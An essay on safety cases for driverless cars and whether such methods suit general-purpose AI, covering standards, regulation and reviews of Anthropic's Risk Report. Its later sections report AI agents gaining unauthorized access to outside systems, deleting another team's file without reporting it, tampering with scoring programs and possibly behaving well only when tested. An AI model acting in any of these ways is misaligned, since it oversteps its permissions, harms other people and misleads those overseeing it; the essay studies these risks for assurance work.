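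ISO changed the document's status to "to be revised" on February 10, 2026. It lists two preliminary projects to replace the document, 8800-1 and 8800-2, as abandoned, so the form of the revision is unclear.

### Safety as a set of constraints

All three standards require a company to argue that its car is acceptably safe, but they leave much of the meaning of "acceptably" undefined. UL 4600 defines "safe" as having an acceptable risk "as defined by the safety case", which the company writes. Koopman and Widen propose instead that a car is acceptably safe if it meets all of a set of safety constraints, which are limits that the people affected place on its risk or behavior.

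Koopman gives eight examples:

- The cars cause no more harm overall than comparable human-driven vehicles.
- They avoid crashes about as well as a competent professional driver.
- They don't substantially raise the risk for any identifiable group of road users.
- They have no unresolved defect of the kind that leads to a recall.
- They obey the rules of the road, except where a reasonable person would break them.
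- They do nothing that could cost a human driver their license.
- They conform to the industry's safety and security standards.
- They don't make transport as a whole more dangerous, for instance by drawing passengers away from safer buses and trains.

A company cannot make up for violating one constraint by doing especially well on another. Koopman and Widen imagine a car that rolls through stop signs when it judges the intersection to be clear. Even if a study found that this reduced rear-end collisions and made the roads safer on balance, they think people would reject a car designed to break the law. Constraints also suit harms that are hard to express as crash risk. Engineers cannot easily calculate how a stopped robotaxi affects a fire across town, but they can require the car to leave the traffic lanes when a fire engine approaches with its siren on.

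A single total can also hide what the software contributes. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes a hypothetical fleet with 10% fewer deaths than average, entirely because of automatic emergency braking. The computer driver makes each car more dangerous than it would be with a person driving, but the automatic braking more than offsets the added risk. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy.

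Constraints still require trade-offs. Somebody has to decide how large an increase in pedestrian risk counts as substantial, which means weighing pedestrians against passengers, as they would have to do when choosing a formula. The advantage of constraints is that people can argue about the limit in public before anyone has a fleet to defend. They may disagree widely. Koopman and Widen cite a 2018 survey study that found people might tolerate driverless cars four or five times as safe as human drivers, but that broad acceptance would take a hundredfold improvement. Waymo's injury record is five to six times better than that of human drivers.

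The constraint on transport as a whole is the hardest to apply, because no single company controls how people travel. A reader of Koopman's newsletter pointed out that robotaxis may let people make trips they could not make before. Those trips add some risk, but they also benefit the people who take them.

### Can a company argue its way to safety?

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT who studies accidents, made the best-known criticism of safety cases in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She argues that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to find evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. She thinks engineers should focus on finding ways the system could be unsafe.

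In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, killing all 14 people aboard. The aircraft belonged to the Ministry of Defence, whose definition of a safety case UL 4600 adopted, and it had a recently completed safety case of its own. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the work on the safety case had missed the danger, largely because the people involved assumed that an aircraft with a 30-year record must be safe anyway.

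Supporters of safety cases have absorbed some of this criticism. UL 4600's prompts force a team to consider dangers that outsiders thought of, and ISO/PAS 8800 includes a worked example of STPA, Leveson's own method for finding hazards. An independent assessor helps less if the assessor works for the company and mostly checks that the paperwork is complete. Safety performance indicators offer better protection because they track problems on the road, such as late detections, however persuasive the argument was. But the company still chooses the indicators and their thresholds, and it could choose a threshold that it expects never to breach.

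Leaving the company to define "safe" creates a similar problem. Koopman and Widen write that users of a standard who care mainly about compliance have a strong incentive to read its definitions in whatever way costs them least. Letting companies set their own limits was reasonable in 2020, when nobody had a large driverless fleet and any fixed limit would have been a guess. The case for it is weaker now that Waymo has published injury rates over hundreds of millions of miles. A regulator could set at least some limits, such as a maximum injury rate for pedestrians, and leave the company to argue that its car will meet them.

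There is also little direct evidence that safety cases prevent accidents, as Leveson pointed out in 2011. Serious accidents are rare, and industries that adopt safety cases usually change other things as well. For example, Britain moved offshore oil safety to a new regulator at about the same time as it introduced safety cases, so nobody can credit either change alone with what followed. Waymo writes safety cases and has a good injury record, but it also has expensive sensors, detailed maps and years of practice. The better argument for safety cases is that the decision to release a car has to rest on some reasoning, and others can challenge that reasoning more easily when it is written down.

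### From voluntary standard to law

Koopman says the car industry is unusual in that nobody really expects its products to conform to its own safety standards. He thinks this will change. In 2026 regulators began to require safety cases, but not conformance to UL 4600.

California now requires companies to prepare a structured safety case covering hardware, software and operations, under rules adopted on April 28 and announced in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Before applying to deploy ordinary driverless cars, a company must also complete 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one. For heavy vehicles, each distance is 500,000 miles. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes that seven kinds of change to a permit, including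 changes to the days of operation, bring new safety-case requirements. In its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026), the DMV says it will accept a thorough description of the safety case instead of all the evidence, and that it does not prescribe a particular standard. It also dropped the word "completed" from its definition of a safety case, because companies must keep refining the case for as long as the system is in use.

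The United Nations forum that writes international vehicle rules adopted its first regulations for fully driverless systems on June 24, 2026. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, show that their cars pose no unreasonable risk and monitor the cars in service. The cars must drive at least as well as a competent human. The rules rely more on the safety case and on monitoring than on pass/fail tests, according to a GlobalAutoRegs session report on the draft. UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month, but a UN official quoted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* said January 2027. They will have no force in the United States until the government writes them into its own regulations.

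A bill in Congress, the *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*, would forbid the sale of a driverless car unless its manufacturer had developed a safety case showing no unreasonable risk. The case would have to describe the company's hazard analysis, its acceptance criteria and how the car responds to emergency vehicles and school buses. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported that the bill advanced by 12 votes to 11 in February, with the Democrat Debbie Dingell voting against it after withdrawing as a co-sponsor. In June, Holland & Knight (2026) wrote that it remained unclear whether the House Energy and Commerce Committee would agree on broader driverless-car legislation.

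Under the bill, no state could ban the sale of a manufacturer's cars once the manufacturer had developed a safety case, which it would have to show to the federal regulator only on request. Leveson's criticism would then matter much more, because a company could gain the right to sell its cars in every state with a safety case that nobody outside the company had read.

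## Whether these methods suit general-purpose AI

The car standards assume a product with a known job, but the same general-purpose AI model may write letters, give medical advice and run programs on a company's computers. Koopman's advice about such systems mostly concerns how people use them. Other researchers have proposed safety cases for the models themselves.

### Koopman on AI beyond cars

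In *Embodied AI Safety*, Koopman draws lessons from robotaxis for other machines that run on learned software, such as medical devices and power plant controls. In *Artificial Intelligence and Auto Safety with Phil Koopman*, a 2025 podcast episode from the Center for Auto Safety, he said a team has to understand safety engineering, security, machine learning and human factors. He thinks many robotaxi problems arose because a team was weak in one of them.

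Safety engineers look for ways a system could fail, and security engineers look for ways somebody could make it fail. In the Embedded interview, Koopman described an attacker as someone searching for holes in the safety case. For example, if the company assumes that its chip supplier installs the right software, the attacker could bribe someone at the supplier. Machine learning is a problem for both fields because their traditional methods depend on software doing the same thing every time.

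People are bad at supervising automation. A driver whose car has stopped at a thousand red lights is not ready to intervene when it runs the next one. Companies still rely on a person to catch the machine's mistakes and then blame that person for missing one, which Koopman calls a "moral crumple zone".

The same problem affects chatbots. Koopman advises anyone who wants to use one to do a hazard analysis first, working out which errors would be serious, what would catch them, and whether that check would really work. A bored reviewer will miss a lot, and even an attentive one often stays close to the first draft, a tendency psychologists call anchoring bias.

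Koopman is harsher about language models than about the software that recognizes pedestrians. That software makes statistical mistakes, but he says a chatbot generates text with reckless disregard for the truth, which is roughly the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit. He doesn't object to a landlord using one to write polite emails to difficult tenants. His description fits a chatbot that answers from memory better than it fits an agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer) that runs its own code and corrects the errors. However, the agent catches only the errors that a test can reveal.

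Koopman has said little about more distant risks. Asked whether the singularity, a hypothetical point at which AI advances beyond human understanding and control, would come in his lifetime, he said he had no opinion, then guessed not, joking that he had just retired. He has a firmer view on liability. When software takes over a decision from a person, he wants the manufacturer to owe the same care the person would have owed, so that injured people can sue for negligence. This would give developers of many kinds of AI a reason to be careful, but they would still have to work out how.

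### The case for carrying the methods over

In *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (2023), Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University who has advised the American road-safety regulator, argued that a language model guesses the next word with the same kind of statistical reasoning that a driverless car uses to guess what is in front of it. Both, she argued, fail in ways that are hard to predict. She also warned that automation replaces human errors in operation with human errors in coding, and that AI needs maintenance as the world changes.

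In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf borrowed more directly from driverless-car safety. She proposed that AI developers define an operational design domain, because nobody can assess a system's risk without knowing where and how people will use it. Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology applied Leveson's work to AI in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). On this view, harm comes from the interaction of software, users and organizations, so nobody can establish safety by examining the model alone.

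Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, reviewed 112 studies and compiled templates for the claims, arguments and evidence that an AI safety case could use. One existing template, by Goemans and colleagues, is for an inability argument, in which a developer argues that a model is safe in some respect because it can't do the harmful thing. The top claim might be that a model lacks dangerous hacking skills. The developer divides this into claims about particular skills, chooses test tasks to represent each one, and argues that the model's poor scores support the top claim. The argument fails if the tasks represent the skills poorly or the testers didn't bring out the model's full abilities.

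Lee and colleagues also describe proposals for keeping the argument current after release. Cârlan and colleagues link claims to live measurements through safety performance indicators, which UL 4600 also requires for cars. Clymer and colleagues sketch a safety case for safeguards against misuse that combines threat models, simulated attacks and the company's plans for responding to problems.

Most of this work consists of templates and sketches. Lee and colleagues' case study examines a tool that helps a government evaluate bids for contracts, which is much closer to a product with a known use than a general-purpose model is.

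### Which parts carry over

Lee and colleagues support safety cases but explain why traditional ones break down for AI. Engineers design an aircraft to a specification, while AI developers discover much of what a model can do after training it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, is more pessimistic about the risk that people lose control of AI. She writes that there are "no settled methods" for measuring it and that companies don't make standardized claims that others could verify or refute.

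| Element | Driverless car | General-purpose model | Does it carry over? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hazard list | Ways to hit or obstruct people | Misuse, bad advice, damage by agents, loss of control | Yes, but with larger gaps |
| Operating domain | Set roads, weather and speeds | Almost anything users ask | For a specific product |
| Baseline | Human crashes per mile | Human performance on some tasks | For some hazards |
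| Field indicators | Late detections, crashes | Incidents found in records of use | Yes, but rates are hard to define |
| Outside assessment | Review of the safety case | Review of the safety case | Yes, if assessors get the evidence |

It is hard to judge how much the hazard list leaves out, but one collection of incidents gives a hint. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* gathers 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from public posts, which a language model sorted into 14 categories. The model labelled 43% of them "other misalignment", almost as many as it placed in the largest named category, "overeagerness". Nobody has verified the reports, and one report can fall into several categories. Still, engineers would want to split an "other" category that large into more specific ones before relying on the list.

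An operating domain makes sense for something like the contract tool, which has known users and documents. But while a robotaxi company chooses its own software updates, the tool's owner may depend on another company's model, and Lee and colleagues point out that the supplier can change that model without notice. The owner's safety case could then become invalid without the owner knowing.

A stated domain also helps only if the system stays inside it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet.

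Developers often use the risk that people already face as a baseline and ask whether a model adds much to it. Lee and colleagues note that the systems used for comparison were often never formally certified. And if each release can be slightly riskier than the one before, the total risk can keep rising without any release failing the test.

Koopman's other yardstick, what a careful and competent person would have done, transfers better to general-purpose AI because it applies to a single action. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. A careful engineer would have checked with the other team first. This yardstick is less useful for dangers that no single person could create,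 such as thousands of copies of a model making the same mistake at once.

Developers can monitor models in great detail because transcripts record what the models wrote and did. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts from security tests and found three of the four incidents. It later discovered that the search had missed some transcripts, including one that contained the fourth. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts of many kinds. An automatic scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the review found no further incidents of similar severity.

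Those numbers show why a rate is hard to define. Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is one in 120 million. The first rate covers only tests in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet, while the second includes a huge number of transcripts in which Claude probably had no chance to do the same kind of harm. Miles driven are a rough measure of exposure to danger, but a much better one than a count of transcripts.

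Using Claude to check Claude also risks what Koopman, in the Embedded interview, calls common cause failure. A DC-10 airliner had three hydraulic lines so that it could survive losing one, but they ran together, and a collapsing floor cut all three. A model that reviews a similar model's work may likewise overlook the same errors.

### What test runs can show

Test runs are much cheaper than road miles, so a large AI company could run millions of them. The formula that RAND applied to deaths requires −ln(0.05) × 1,000,000, or about 3 million, trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below one in a million. But the formula assumes that the trials are independent and represent the conditions of real use, and test runs of a model seldom meet either condition.

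Suppose the 3 million runs consist of 3,000 scenarios, each repeated 1,000 times. If the scenario alone determines whether the model fails, the repeats add no information, and the developer effectively has 3,000 trials, enough to show a failure rate below one in 1,000.

Weaker dependence also reduces what the runs can show. Survey statisticians divide the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. With 1,000 runs per scenario and a correlation of only 0.1, the 3 million runs provide as much evidence as about 30,000 independent ones. They can show only that the failure rate is below about one in 10,000, a limit a hundred times higher than the target.

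The test scenarios are also not a random sample of what users will ask. Testers, like the developers of a driving simulator, base them on dangers they already have in mind, while users make unexpected requests and some deliberately look for weaknesses.

A model may also recognize that it is being tested and behave differently. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that this awareness may be more common than the company believes. Volkswagen deliberately built similar behavior into its diesel software, which detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only while they lasted. Researchers noticed the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on the road. If a model behaves well only when it recognizes a test, even a billion successful tests would not show how it behaves the rest of the time.

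The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI security company Gray Swan in December 2026, shows both the value and the limits of a good test. One of its benchmarks measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for instance by tampering with the program that scores their work. The published figure is the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, while Faisal reports 62.8% for Google's older Gemini 3.8 Flash. Differences that large are useful to customers. Gray Swan also keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them, which partly addresses Cotra's worry that training teaches models to game benchmarks.

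The average can still hide a risk hot spot. An agent would score 0.8% if it cheated in 0.8% of runs in every scenario, but also if it cheated in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. The number of scenarios also limits the conclusion. According to Faisal, the 25 scenarios use 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. If each scenario counts as one trial and a model never cheated, Gray Swan could conclude with 95% confidence only that the model cheats in fewer than about 11% of scenarios. Even that conclusion would hold only if Gray Swan had drawn its scenarios at random from the work agents do.

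None of these calculations covers a failure so severe that it must never happen. The invented robotaxi company in the road-worker example could learn from 80 late detections because nobody was hurt, but a developer whose model helped cause a global catastrophe might have no chance to correct its safety case.

Designers of nuclear reactors face a similar problem, and they study small failures that could share a cause with a large one. The title of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, suggests that cheating might be a similar warning sign in AI. But Gray Swan's figures cover only ordinary tasks, so they can't establish that link, and a model that had learned to behave well under observation would get a good score.

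How much this matters depends on what kind of problem AI safety is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, writes that if AI safety mainly takes operational excellence and people who care, Anthropic could probably manage it, but that if the problems go well beyond that, "things look rather grim for everyone". Safety engineering would help a company a lot in the first case. In the second, it might show that the company has no good argument for releasing its model, which would be useful only if the company then withheld the model.

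### METR's review of a safety argument

Anthropic's Risk Report, published in August 2026, contains something close to a safety case. Its section on misalignment, in which models act against the intentions of the people responsible for them, lists eight numbered claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. Another is that Anthropic is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment that affects a model's behavior broadly.

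Anthropic supports the second claim with four narrower ones, based on its experience with earlier models, its experience with adversarially designed training, how it trained the current models, and its assessment of their behavior. It calls the danger only "somewhat unlikely" on two of these grounds, so the stronger conclusion depends on combining all four. That works to the extent that they don't share a weakness. If the models recognize tests, for example, both the experience with earlier models and the assessment of the current ones could be misleading, just as one collapsing floor cut all three hydraulic lines.

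METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reviewed this section in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July 2026, but mostly for a different reason. They thought the models weren't capable enough to cause one, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the Risk Report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

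That disagreement matters, even though both sides reached the same conclusion, because an argument that a model can't do something holds only until a more capable model arrives. Signs of this were already visible in the summer. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates research.

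Jurkovic and colleagues did more than UL 4600 requires of an assessor, because they judged whether the argument was convincing and published their disagreement. But they describe the review as "relatively lightweight", and they based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the Risk Report. After reading examples that the public version left out, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

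METR had much more access for a second project, on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. But in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose whether they depended on redacted material. Much of that material had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

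Cotra argues that the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgment. Driverless-car companies can keep their safety cases private too, but outsiders can at least compare crashes with miles driven. Outsiders have no comparable record for the risk that METR was assessing.
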